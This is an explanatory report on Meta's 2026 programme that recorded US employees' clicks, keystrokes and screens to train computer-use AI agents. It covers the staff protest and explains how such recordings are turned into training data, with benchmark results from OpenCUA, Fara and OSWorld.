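# The Meta employees' protest against mouse-tracking software used to train AI

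## Meta, its workforce and its AI plans before April 2026

In the spring of 2026, employees of Meta, the US company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, protested against software that recorded how they used their work computers. Under its Model Capability Initiative (MCI), Meta logged US employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screen content to train AI models. Staff protested with a petition and, on 12 May, with flyers in several US offices. Meta suspended the programme on 22 June after leaving sensitive data exposed, as Stan reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). By 15 September, Meta had neither resumed nor cancelled the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). More than 1,800 employees had signed the petition, and Meta indicated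 that taking part would be optional if the recording resumed. The company had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

### The company and the people who run it

Meta (2026) reported $201 billion in revenue for 2025, of which $196 billion came from advertising. Its net profit was $60 billion. About 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day that December.

Meta had 78,865 employees worldwide at the end of 2025, 6 percent more than a year earlier. Meta did not give the US share in those results, so the figure is only an upper limit on the number of people whose computers MCI could record. Meta (2026) reported a headcount of 75,472 in its results for the second quarter of 2026, but this still included about 8,000 people affected by the layoffs of 20 May. Without them, the headcount was about 67,500.

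Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta and is its chairman and chief executive, according to the company's *Media Gallery*, a list of its executives. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, features in the story of MCI almost as often as Zuckerberg. He joined in 2006 as roughly the tenth engineer and built the original News Feed, according to his official Meta biography, *Andrew ‘Boz’ Bosworth*. He also leads a new group, the Agent Transformation Accelerator, which aims to change how Meta works by using AI agents, and to speed up improvements to the company's core models. A programme like MCI would serve both aims, because the work the agents are supposed to take over also provides the examples for training them.

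### Catching up in AI

In mid-2025 Meta appeared to have fallen behind in AI. Its Llama models are large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, and Meta gave them away for others to use and modify. The latest generation, Llama 4, had disappointed. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had repeatedly delayed the largest version, and critics accused Meta of publishing misleading benchmark figures. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, while OpenAI, Google and several others did.

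In response, Meta announced on 12 June 2025 that it would pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, would move to Meta. At the end of the month Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that he was putting all the company's work on large models into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It included the Llama teams, the AI product teams, an older research group and a new lab for the next generation of models. In the memo, which Fortune printed in full, he gave the goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone", superintelligence being AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. He also introduced eleven new researchers, most of them from rival laboratories. Wang took charge of the labs as Meta's first chief AI officer, according to *Alexandr Wang*, the company's biography of him.

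Scale sold human labour. In its early years, its workers drew boxes around pedestrians or dogs in street photographs so that self-driving cars could better predict what was in front of them, as O'Brien explains in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). In this work, called data labelling, a person supplies the right answer for an example, and a model trains on both. When language models became a business, Scale's workers moved on to preparing training data for them and testing their performance. Most of the large AI developers, including Meta, were Scale's customers. Meta's stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale remained an independent company. So apart from a closer commercial relationship, Meta mainly got Wang and a small group of his colleagues for its $14.3 billion.

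In a 2024 interview quoted in *The week that Meta employees became training data*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, Wang called a lack of data the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities that developers wanted AI agents to have. He said there was "no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere" and that somebody would have to work out how to produce it. Platformer takes MCI to be one attempt to do that. This is a fairly safe inference, because Roytburg's *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (2026) reports that the memo disclosing the programme appeared in an internal channel belonging to Wang's labs.

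Meta's capital expenditure, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as data centres, rose from $28 billion in 2023, by Fortune's figure, to $72 billion in 2025. In January 2026 Meta forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for the year. Accounts of the protest usually repeat the upper figure and often call all of it AI spending, but the forecast covered both the Superintelligence Labs and the "core business", and Meta published no split between them. By July Meta expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left over from operations after such investment, fell to $784 million in the second quarter, from $8.5 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

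Zuckerberg expected AI to change how Meta's employees worked as well as its products. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) quotes his prediction on a January earnings call that AI would begin to change people's work "dramatically" during 2026. He also said that Meta was starting to see one very talented person finish projects that used to need big teams.

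Internally, Meta went much further than these remarks and considered shrinking many existing teams by 60 percent through layoffs and transfers, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. The plan assumed that AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before. It included rounds of cuts in May and November, but Meta dropped the second. Platformer found that employees were already trading rumours in April of cuts much larger than those Meta had announced, and if the Reuters account is right, those rumours had some basis.

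### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no help, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question and stops. For example, an agent asked to book a meeting room looks up the calendar, picks a room, sends the booking and reads the reply. If somebody else has taken the room in the meantime, it tries another. At each step, a language model chooses what to do, and ordinary software carries out that choice and feeds the result back to the model for the next one.

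Many agents act through interfaces that engineers wrote for programs to use. An agent using a calendar, for example, sends it commands and receives data in fixed formats. But much office software has no such interface, or has one that covers only some of its functions. A computer-use agent instead operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It receives an image of the screen and responds with an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a few words. It repeats this with a new image after each action until the task is complete.

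In principle this works with any program a person can use, which appeals to a company that wants to automate office work in general rather than one application at a time. In practice, an agent that opens the wrong dropdown menu may click an entry and carry on where a person would close the menu, and every later step then starts from a mistake. According to Roytburg, Meta's memo gave dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts as its examples of what the company's models did badly. A Meta spokesperson told her that models meant to help with everyday computer tasks "need real examples of how people actually use them".

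### Jobs at will and company laptops

Most employees in the United States work at will, which means either side can end the job at any time, without notice, for any reason the law does not forbid, or for none. Forbidden reasons include race, sex, religion and retaliation for certain legally protected acts. For example, the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935 protects employees who act together over their working conditions. A written contract or union agreement can replace the at-will default, and Montana requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period. An engineer in California normally has neither kind of protection. In Britain, an employer must have a fair reason to dismiss anyone who has passed a qualifying period.

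This made it risky for a Meta employee acting alone to refuse to work on a recorded laptop, because they would have had little recourse if Meta had fired them.

US employers may also generally monitor the computers they supply, since they own them. The staff handbook usually warns employees not to expect privacy on these computers, and employees who keep using them after that warning have, for most legal purposes, consented. Some states, including New York, require employers to give notice first. Large companies have long monitored work computers for leaks and malicious software, so an office worker at a technology firm would hardly have been surprised to learn that the security department could see what was on a work laptop.

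The Next Web reports that EU rules on workplace surveillance are stricter than US federal law, both on worker consent and on whether the monitoring is proportionate to its purpose. Platformer says Meta could not run MCI in Europe because of European privacy law and worker protections, and remarks drily that employees could opt out only by moving there.

Meta's US office staff had no union, so no collective agreement limited the grounds on which Meta could dismiss them or set terms for surveillance. Meta also had no elected staff representatives to consult before it installed the software. Employees who objected could tell a manager or post on the internal message boards. Any stronger protest needed colleagues willing to put their names to it a few weeks before a large round of layoffs.

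### Who had worked under monitoring before

Another part of the workforce behind Meta's products had long been closely monitored. Content moderators decide whether posts break the rules of Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has relied heavily on contractors for this work. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, began reporting on them in 2019. He found that automated systems tracked their work closely and that a moderator could be fired for just a few errors in a week. He describes similar surveillance and job insecurity among data labellers and among model raters, the people who score a model's answers so that developers can improve it.

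MCI recorded Meta's own full-time employees to train a model. Error counts are used to judge moderators, but Meta promised not to use the MCI recordings in performance reviews. Labellers also produce training data, but they know that the labels are the product and take the job on those terms. Meta's employees had taken jobs writing code or selling advertising, and the recordings were a by-product of that work. Roytburg reports that the memo told them they could help the models simply by doing their daily work.

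In January 2026, Roytburg writes, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors, through a training-data firm called Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs after removing anything confidential. This raises problems because the files may belong to a former employer, but the contractors could at least look through them before handing them over. Workers have much less chance to do that when software logs their keystrokes as they type.

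Meta could have kept buying such data from outside suppliers, but they carried risks too. In April 2026, a breach at Mercor, another of its data-labelling vendors, put parts of Meta's AI training pipeline at risk, and Meta temporarily froze some data work, according to The Next Web. Late that month, Zuckerberg promoted recording Meta's own staff as a way for models to "learn from watching really smart people do things", according to Common Dreams. By that reasoning, a recording of an experienced engineer at work would be more useful than one of a contractor acting out a scripted task.

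Platformer compares all this to Taylorism, the practice of early twentieth-century managers who timed factory workers with stopwatches and broke skilled jobs into small motions that they could speed up and give to cheaper workers. The comparison holds only in part. MCI also records workers' skills in order to hand the work over, in this case to software. But it set nobody's pace, and Newton, who concedes that it is not exactly a stopwatch, expected most employees to feel no effect from it at first. Before MCI, Meta's engineers had mostly built systems from data that contractors had labelled, rather than having their own work recorded.

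## How recordings of people using computers train AI agents

Language models learned to write from text that people had already put on the internet, but office work leaves no such archive. A finished expense report shows the amounts and categories, but not which menus someone opened to enter them or how they recovered from a wrong click. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on a small computer-use agent, describes this lack of data as holding back the whole field. Alexandr Wang had complained of it in 2024, before he joined Meta.

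By April 2026 the shortage had become a commercial problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently released tools that let an agent control a user's computer or browser, according to LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), and Meta wanted agents of its own. Platformer adds that developers had by then used most of the easily available human-written text, and that more companies were producing data nobody else had because they feared running out.

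### Trajectories and imitation learning

A log of clicks becomes useful for training once a developer has turned it into a trajectory, which is a goal followed by pairs of a screen and the action a person took on seeing it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA* (neither of them is Meta's Wang) use this form for a large public collection of recordings. In symbols, a trajectory is

$$(g, \langle o_0, a_0\rangle, \langle o_1, a_1\rangle, \ldots, \langle o_T, a_T\rangle)$$

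Here $g$ is the goal in words, $o_t$ is an image of the screen at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that followed, and $T$ is the number of the last step. An action is a short line of text such as `click(612, 388)`, which means a click 612 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 388 from the top. Language models predict text, so a developer can train one to produce actions in much the same way.

Imitation learning trains the model to predict what the person did at each step. Formally, it looks for

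$$\max_\theta \sum_{D} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

$D$ is the collection of recordings, so the first sum runs over every trajectory in it and the second over every step of that trajectory. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid \ldots)$ is the probability that the model, with those parameters, gives to the recorded action $a_t$, given the goal, the earlier screens and actions, and the current screen. The vertical bar means "given". The logarithm turns a long product of probabilities into a sum, and sharply lowers the total when the model gives a recorded action a probability near zero. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the total as large as possible.

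A single screenshot takes up a lot of a model's input, so the OpenCUA and Fara-7B models receive only the three most recent screenshots, plus the earlier steps as text.

This formula rewards the model for matching the person at each step, not for finishing the task. That includes matching the person's mistakes, unless someone removes them first.

### An example: the dropdown in an expense form

Suppose an employee has a taxi receipt to claim. The goal is "File the taxi receipt under Travel", and the amount is already in the form. The recording might then look like this:

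| Step | Screen | Recorded action | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The form, with "Select…" in the category field | `click(612, 388)` | Which field holds the category, and that a click opens it |
| 1 | An open list running from Accommodation to Software | `scroll(0, -5)` | An entry that is not in view may be further down |
| 2 | The rest of the list, including Training and Travel | `click(598, 471)` | To match the entry to the word in the goal |
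| 3 | The form, with "Travel" in the category field | `click(840, 702)`, on the Save button | The choice does not count until the form is saved |
| 4 | A confirmation message | `terminate('success')` | When to stop |

A poorly trained model is likely to go wrong at step 1, because the correct menu entry is off screen while several wrong ones are visible. If the model at first gives scrolling a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest over the visible entries, the step adds log 0.2, or about −1.61, to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the step adds only −0.11. One recording changes the parameters very little, so the model needs recordings of many different forms, with menus of different lengths in different places, to learn to scroll rather than memorize the position of one particular list.

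An experienced user might press T until Travel came up instead of scrolling. Both ways are correct, and a model needs recordings of both to use either reliably. This is presumably why Meta's memo named keyboard shortcuts along with dropdown menus.

Wang and colleagues found agents failing at step 3. An agent would change a setting correctly in a browser or code editor but fail the task by finishing without clicking "Save".

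### How small errors add up

If an agent picks the right action with probability $p$ at every step, and one wrong action ruins the task, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. An agent with 99 percent reliability per step completes the five-step expense form 95 percent of the time, but a 50-step task only about 60 percent of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$). At 95 percent per step, it completes the 50-step task 8 percent of the time. To complete that task nine times out of ten, it needs 99.8 percent reliability per step.

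The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from them, but real agents can do worse or better than it predicts. A wrong click leads to a screen that competent people rarely reach, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there, and a second error becomes more likely than the first. But an agent trained on recordings of people noticing and undoing their mistakes can sometimes undo its own. For this reason, OpenCUA accepted recordings with errors, although earlier collections had required flawless ones.

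For the Fara-7B project, Awadallah and colleagues had AI agents attempt large numbers of web tasks and found that longer attempts succeeded less often. When the task was to buy a list of three to seven items, they threw out up to a quarter of the completed attempts because the agent kept repeating itself. With a single item, the agent got stuck this way only 7.5 percent of the time.

### From a raw log to a training example

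The path of the mouse is among the least useful things Meta's programme could record, although news reports often called the programme "mouse tracking". A click at (598, 471) selects "Travel" on one screen and might delete a file on another, so a model can't learn from the click without a record of the screen. Wang and colleagues keep only the start and end points of each mouse movement, merge a burst of scrolling into one action, and merge single key presses into typed text. This reduces the thousands of raw events in a typical task to an average of 18.6 steps.

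Researchers also have to choose carefully which moment of the screen to keep. When a click happens, the cursor is already on the right button, so a model trained on such images would learn to look for the cursor rather than the button. To avoid this, they go back to before the mouse began to move and take the last frame that looks different.

Platformer described MCI as taking occasional snapshots of the screen. If so, many of the recorded clicks would have had no matching image, and Meta could have made little use of them. Capturing the screen at every action would make the recordings more useful for training, but also more intrusive, because they would include more of employees' messages, medical appointments and users' personal data.

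The people who made OpenCUA's recordings wrote down what they were trying to do, but software that runs silently in the background while people work doesn't record their goals. A working day's log might go from an expense form to a chat, then to a spreadsheet, and back to the form. The log has to be divided into tasks, each with a written goal, and with thousands of employees, another AI model will do this. It compares the screens before and after and writes the instruction that best fits.

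Wang and colleagues found that many goals were too vague even when people had written them themselves, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite them. Inferring a goal from clicks alone is harder. An employee who picks Travel after reading the receipt leaves the same log as one who picks it because a manager told them to in person. If the inferred goal is wrong, the agent learns the wrong reason for a correct click and will repeat the click where it doesn't belong.

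### Recordings from hired annotators

OpenCUA, a project of the University of Hong Kong, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI and several other universities, is the best public test of how well AI agents can learn from human recordings. Wang and colleagues recruited annotators through crowd-work platforms and annotation companies and had them install a recorder on their own computers. The annotators chose from a list of about 200 applications and websites and carried out tasks meant to take more than 15 steps. They signed consent forms and could review and edit each recording before submitting it. The published collection, AgentNet, holds 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux.

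The team tested the resulting models on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, where a script checks whether the agent achieved the right result. Their first attempt, a model trained directly on 27,000 recordings, completed only 4.4 percent of the tasks.

They then had Claude write reasoning for each step, covering what had changed on the screen, whether the last action had worked, and what to do next. A small model trained on the same number of recordings with this reasoning added reached 18.5 percent. Clicks alone evidently leave out most of what a model needs, which Claude had to supply here.

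The largest OpenCUA model scored 45.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with 5.0 percent for the general model the team built it from. That gain cannot be attributed to the recordings alone, because the team also trained the model on 8,000 trajectories that an OpenAI model had helped produce and on a large amount of general text and images. Still, average scores more than doubled when the team increased the number of Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000. Models also did best on the operating system they had trained on, which is some evidence for collecting data in the setting where the agent will work.

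### Volunteers, videos and synthetic data

AgentNet's annotators fall somewhere between paid volunteers and contractors. A laboratory can pay volunteers to leave a recorder running while they use their computers as usual. This captures natural behaviour, but the recordings lack stated goals and contain a good deal of private material that has to be removed. Recordings of contractors carrying out set tasks have clear goals, but the contractors are acting out work they have no stake in, often in software that is new to them.

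Videos of people using software, such as online tutorials, are plentiful and mostly free, but they show the screen without recording the clicks. A developer can train a separate model on a smaller set of recordings that include both, then use it to label the other videos by inferring the action between two frames. The labels will contain errors, and few people post tutorials for a company's internal tools.

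Synthetic trajectories are recordings of AI agents, rather than people, using computers. To train Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues had one language model invent tasks for real websites, such as booking two cinema tickets. Two agents then attempted each task, one planning and the other operating the browser, and language models ran three checks to determine which attempts had succeeded. Most attempts failed. Only 3 percent of the flight bookings passed, or 11 percent with a service that made browser sessions more reliable. Even so, the team ended up with 145,603 trajectories at about $1 each, or roughly $150,000 in total.

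The checks agreed with human judges 83 percent of the time and passed about one in six of the attempts that people judged to have failed. Even so, the resulting model, Fara-7B, completed 73.5 percent of the tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites, compared with 70.9 percent for a much larger OpenAI model. Fara-7B's score fell to 62 percent when an outside company had people, rather than a language model, grade the results.

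The method also left Fara-7B without examples of what happens after a login, purchase or sent message, because the agents stopped before each one for safety. To provide such examples, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, built six simulated sites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace, where an agent could send a message or confirm a purchase without consequences. They first recorded people using real sites of the same kind. A coding agent then wrote a working copy from those recordings, and people corrected it over three to five rounds.

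OpenAI's GPT-5.4 served as the teacher, producing the trajectories on both simulated and live sites. The largest Fara-1.5 model completed 72.3 percent of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular websites, up from 34.1 percent for the original Fara-7B. The teacher reached 83.4 percent, which the team regards as a rough upper limit for this kind of imitation. The approach is therefore more useful to a company that wants a low-cost copy of a strong agent than to one trying to surpass the strongest.

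Reinforcement learning can go beyond the teacher, because the model learns from the outcome of its own attempts. The aim here is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt that the model itself makes, $R(\tau)$ is the reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attempts. In the expense example, a simulated expense system would check whether the receipt had ended up under Travel, however the agent got it there. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

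Reinforcement learning needs a copy of the software that the agent can safely break and a reliable way to check the result. It also needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, since a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from. Developers therefore usually start with imitation, where human recordings help most. Fara-1.5 used its simulated sites only to produce and check examples for imitation, but similar sites would also work for reinforcement learning.

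### What the leading agents can do

Scores on OSWorld-Verified rose quickly in the year before MCI and kept rising after it. In October 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9 percent of the tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results. In March 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 75.0 percent and became the first model to pass the human baseline of 72.4 percent, according to FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance*. A comparison by R&D World (2026) lists scores of 78.7 percent for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the week the news of MCI broke, and 85.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

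In early August, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent, the highest among models that work through the screen alone. Meta's own Muse Spark 1.1 had scored 80.7 percent in July. One system that combines a model with extra software, and can also write code, scored 90.2 percent. With scores this high, the benchmark no longer separates the best agents very well.

OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, is much harder, has far longer tasks, and gives partial credit for incomplete work. GPT-5.5 scored 49.5 percent on it, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 percent for the model of that name, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score on the list kept by Steel.dev, 77.9 percent, but Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading, so that score can't safely be compared directly with the others. Fable 5.1 scored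 41.7 percent when only fully completed tasks were counted. A gap of about that size is expected from compounding error, since an agent can get most of a long task right and still not complete it. OpenAI has since released a newer model, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements.

### How far Meta needed its employees' recordings

For the skills that Meta's spokesperson named, such as clicking buttons and navigating dropdown menus, the case for recording employees looks weak. At least one rival's model had passed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified before MCI began, and the Fara papers describe in detail how to produce this kind of data for about a dollar a task. Muse Spark 1.1 got its score less than three months after the programme started, and Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings. The leading laboratories keep their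 training data secret, so large, undisclosed collections of human recordings may account for some of their scores. That would show that such recordings help, but not that they have to come from a company's own staff.

The argument for recording employees is stronger for internal tools that only Meta's staff may open, because contractors cannot demonstrate them and no tutorials cover them. OpenCUA's results also suggest that agents perform best in environments like those they were trained in. If Meta mainly wanted agents to take over work inside the company, its employees were the obvious source of recordings.

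Meta's employees could also have supplied a great deal of data. If 10,000 employees each did ten short tasks a day, they would produce more than four times as many tasks in one day as AgentNet contains. But the Fara-1.5 paper argues, based on other recent work as well as its own, that variety in the software matters more than the number of recordings. The staff of one company mostly use the same few tools. The paper's simulated sites suggest a way to train agents with much less data. Some recordings from people who know a tool would be enough to build a copy of it, and agents could then practise on the copy.

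Neither OpenCUA nor the Fara papers compare skilled employees with contractors, so it is harder to say whether the employees produce better data. An engineer is no better than anyone else at opening a dropdown, but skill matters in longer tasks, which require knowing which figure looks wrong, what to check next and when to ask a colleague. Zuckerberg's argument that models should learn from watching very capable people is plausible for this kind of work. But a log captures this judgment worst, because the expert's reasons are not on the screen and a model has to make them up afterwards.

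Experts also get interrupted at work, open things they turn out not to need, and leave tasks half done. Awadallah and colleagues reject even successful trajectories if they contain too many wasted steps, because an agent that imitates them becomes slow. A good part of an ordinary working day would probably fail that test. People who know they are being recorded may also change what they do. An anonymous source told LeadDev that employees would move to other devices for much of the activity Meta wanted to capture.

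Data from skilled staff is probably better for specialised work, provided that they choose the task, write down the goal and explain their decisions as they go. Meta did not ask employees to do any of this for MCI, so a contractor with a clear task and a written goal may well produce a more useful recording than an employee tracked by MCI. Recording a few hundred willing specialists would probably have given Meta better data per hour than recording everybody, with far fewer private messages.

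## The announcement of the tracking programme, April 2026

Meta announced in a memo on Tuesday, 21 April 2026 that it would record its entire US workforce. An AI research scientist posted the memo in the internal channel of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reuters obtained it and published the main points the same day, in a story that Allwork.Space carried as *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026).

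A day earlier, Bosworth had told employees in a memo that Meta would collect more data internally and would be "rigorous" about gathering data and tests for "all the types of interactions we have as we go about our work". He did not explain what data he meant or say that Meta was about to install tracking software on their laptops.

### What the software recorded

MCI logged mouse movements, click locations and keystrokes, and occasionally took snapshots of the screen for context. It ran only on apps and websites on a list made by Meta, which included Gmail, Google's GChat, the code editor VSCode, and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant. Meta's public statement mentioned only "certain applications". The full list had more than 200 apps and websites, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, and the software could also capture messages that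 colleagues abroad sent to US staff.

The programme covered only workers in the United States, both full-time employees and contingent workers such as contractors and temporary staff. Meta excluded Europe and the rest of the world for similar legal reasons, according to several workers quoted in WIRED's *Meta’s New Reality*.

Meta already monitored its employees before April 2026. They agree to monitoring when they join, according to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*, and a source quoted in Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* said Meta had monitored activity on its own machines in some form for years. The April programme put the records to a new use, training AI. A security team typically goes through an employee's records when it suspects a leak or an intrusion, so most employees can expect nobody to look at theirs. Training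 a model uses everyone's records, and the valuable ones are those of ordinary work.

### AI for Work, the Agent Transformation Accelerator and MCI

Some reports from that week confuse three names. AI for Work was Bosworth's existing campaign to get Meta's staff to use AI. He renamed it the Agent Transformation Accelerator (ATA) in his memo of 20 April. MCI was the recording programme, and Meta's spokesman Andy Stone confirmed to Reuters that its data would be one of the inputs to the ATA.

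The tracking initiative, MCI, was one of several sources of data for the Agent Transformation Accelerator, so Meta could stop the tracking and still hand work to agents. Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program* calls the tracking initiative the Agent Transformation Accelerator, which makes the Accelerator look much smaller than it was.

AI for Work was already putting pressure on employees before it changed its name. It included company-wide training, such as an "AI Transformation Week" in which staff learned to use agents for coding, summaries and reports. One internal target was for 65 percent of engineers to use AI to write more than three quarters of their committed code (code saved to the project's shared record) in the first half of 2026, according to Particle.news' *Meta Accelerates AI Pivot With Training, Coding Targets and New 'Pod' Roles*.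 Meta urged employees to use agents even where this slowed them down in the short term, and was replacing some job titles with the general title "AI builder".

In March Meta also set up an Applied AI engineering team to improve its models' coding and develop agents that could do most of the work of building, testing and releasing its products. In April it began moving engineers to the team, at least 1,000 of them by WIRED's count. Those who refused risked being laid off, and some people at the company called the transfers a "draft". Common Dreams reported that the team would use the data from MCI to build AI tools.

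Bosworth's aim was for agents to "primarily do the work" while employees would "direct, review and help them improve". He called this "a closed loop", in which agents would see where people had felt the need to step in, and would do better the next time.

If an agent drafts a code change and the engineer reviewing it replaces two lines with three others, a recorder in the code editor captures both the draft and the correction. Meta can then use that example to train the next version of the agent to write the three lines itself. Such corrections would provide examples of recovering from mistakes, which ordinary recordings mostly lack. If this works, the engineer will have less to correct with each new version.

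The two memos gave employees different ideas of what the recordings were for. The research scientist wrote about dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, narrow skills that few people would object to a machine having, while Bosworth wrote about agents doing most of the job. He didn't address how many people Meta would need to direct and review the agents, and Reuters was already reporting that the company planned to lay off 10 percent of its staff from 20 May. Meta confirmed the layoffs later that week. Understandably, many employees interpreted the first memo in light of the second.

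### Meta's case for the programme

Meta's official argument was that agents for everyday computer tasks have to learn from real examples. It made the same argument to staff in an internal announcement that Business Insider obtained. Stone also said that Meta had safeguards for "sensitive content" and would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. Another spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, repeated these assurances to WIRED in May.

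At a company-wide meeting on 30 April, Zuckerberg explained why Meta wanted to record its own employees rather than contractors. In a recording that the labour-focused outlet More Perfect Union later published, he said that the average intelligence of Meta's employees was "significantly higher" than that of the people it could otherwise get to do tasks. For example, if employees built tools and solved tasks that helped teach a model to code, he expected Meta's models to improve faster than those of competitors without "thousands and thousands of extremely strong engineers".

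The example fits MCI rather badly, because MCI recorded whatever people were doing, including their email, not problems they were solving specifically to train a model.

Staff anger also rose sharply, WIRED's sources said, when Zuckerberg seemed to imply that Meta preferred monitoring staff to monitoring contractors because staff were smarter. He may have meant it as a compliment to the staff present, but to employees worried about their jobs it also meant that their skill was the reason for recording them.

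At the same meeting he went further than Stone on privacy. He told employees that "no human is looking at or watching what people are doing on their ...", and he ruled out surveillance and performance tracking. He said Meta was only feeding "a very large amount of content" into a model so that it could learn how smart people use computers.

He also said that Meta had explained little at the launch because it did not want its rivals to find out, according to Telecomlive's *In ‘leaked’ audio from Meta townhall, CEO Mark Zuckerberg tells employees*. Stone had already confirmed to Reuters on 21 April that Meta was using employees' computers for AI training, so Telecomlive is wrong to present this as something Meta had until then avoided saying publicly. Secrecy might explain why Meta gave so few technical details, but not why staff heard so little about how it would protect their own information,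 since a competitor would have learned almost nothing from that.

Meta's promise to keep the tracking data out of performance reviews deserves some credit, since the company made it on the first day and its chief executive repeated it, but employees had reasons to be wary. WIRED reports that Meta already tracked how much each employee used AI and showed them how they compared with groups of colleagues. According to Particle.news, internal guidance tied reviews to what people achieved with AI. Clayton denied that Meta had changed how it judged performance and said it evaluated people on their impact. Still, Meta was asking employees to believe that the new data would not affect their reviews when data on their AI use seemed to be starting to.

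### The first questions and Bosworth's replies

The comments under the announcement on Meta's internal platform were hostile from the start. The comment with the most support came from an engineering manager: "This makes me super uncomfortable. How do we opt out?" Bosworth answered that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop, and colleagues responded with crying, shocked and angry emojis. Entrepreneur, Platformer and the New York Times report his answer in slightly different words, perhaps because he gave it more than once, but the substance is the same.

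The reply left employees the option of using a device Meta didn't own for private tasks, such as reading a bank statement or messaging a doctor, but they still had to work on the recorded machine. Some employees told WIRED they had found ways to avoid the tracking or had delayed the installation. Meta offered no official way to stop the recording until June, when it introduced a 30-minute pause.

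Platformer obtained screenshots of the discussions and found that many of the questions were about personal data. Meta staff handle information about the users of its apps, and they asked how the company would keep users' personal details out of the recordings. They also asked about their own health and financial information, particularly because the software could track their activity in Gmail.

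Bosworth replied that Gmail was "an approved context", and that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. The advice was sound, and many security departments would give it, but it implied that the software could not recognise and skip personal Gmail accounts. It also did nothing to protect users' data, which employees could hardly avoid opening at work.

Others asked whether the project had gone through a privacy review, and of what kind. "This project completed a privacy review", Bosworth wrote, adding that he wasn't sure what they meant by kind but that it was "the usual kind?" Meta later stood by the claim that the project had been reviewed. In June Stephane Kasriel, a vice president who oversees AI research, wrote to staff that the launch protections had gone through "several layers of risk review", according to Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back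 Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). Neither man described what the reviewers had examined. The usual review for a new product feature might not have been much use here, because it would not necessarily cover the consequences of collecting screen content from thousands of people who work with other people's private data.

Employees reacted to Bosworth's tone as well as to the policy. "Your callousness to the concerns of your own employees is concerning", one told him, the New York Times reported. Another called the programme "incredibly demoralizing". A veteran employee told WIRED that Bosworth "belittled and berated" people who objected by citing Meta's past breaches of user data, and a second employee confirmed it. Both spoke anonymously. His published replies are milder than that, curt and a little mocking, but they are only a small part of the discussion.

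The Times wrote that employees "revolted" when they learned of the programme. In April the revolt consisted of comments and emojis that employees posted under their own names on a Meta-run platform. A legal staffer at Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, told WIRED that MCI had suddenly turned people across the company into privacy zealots.

### What Meta left unexplained

The reaction was strong enough that Meta sent a second memo the same Tuesday, conceding that "there has been a lot of concern about this". According to *Meta employees freak out at training their replacements* (Heath, 2026), Meta assured employees that the tool would not read files or attachments. It also said it would mask screen content during training so that the model could not memorise it, and would keep the raw data under "very tight access control".

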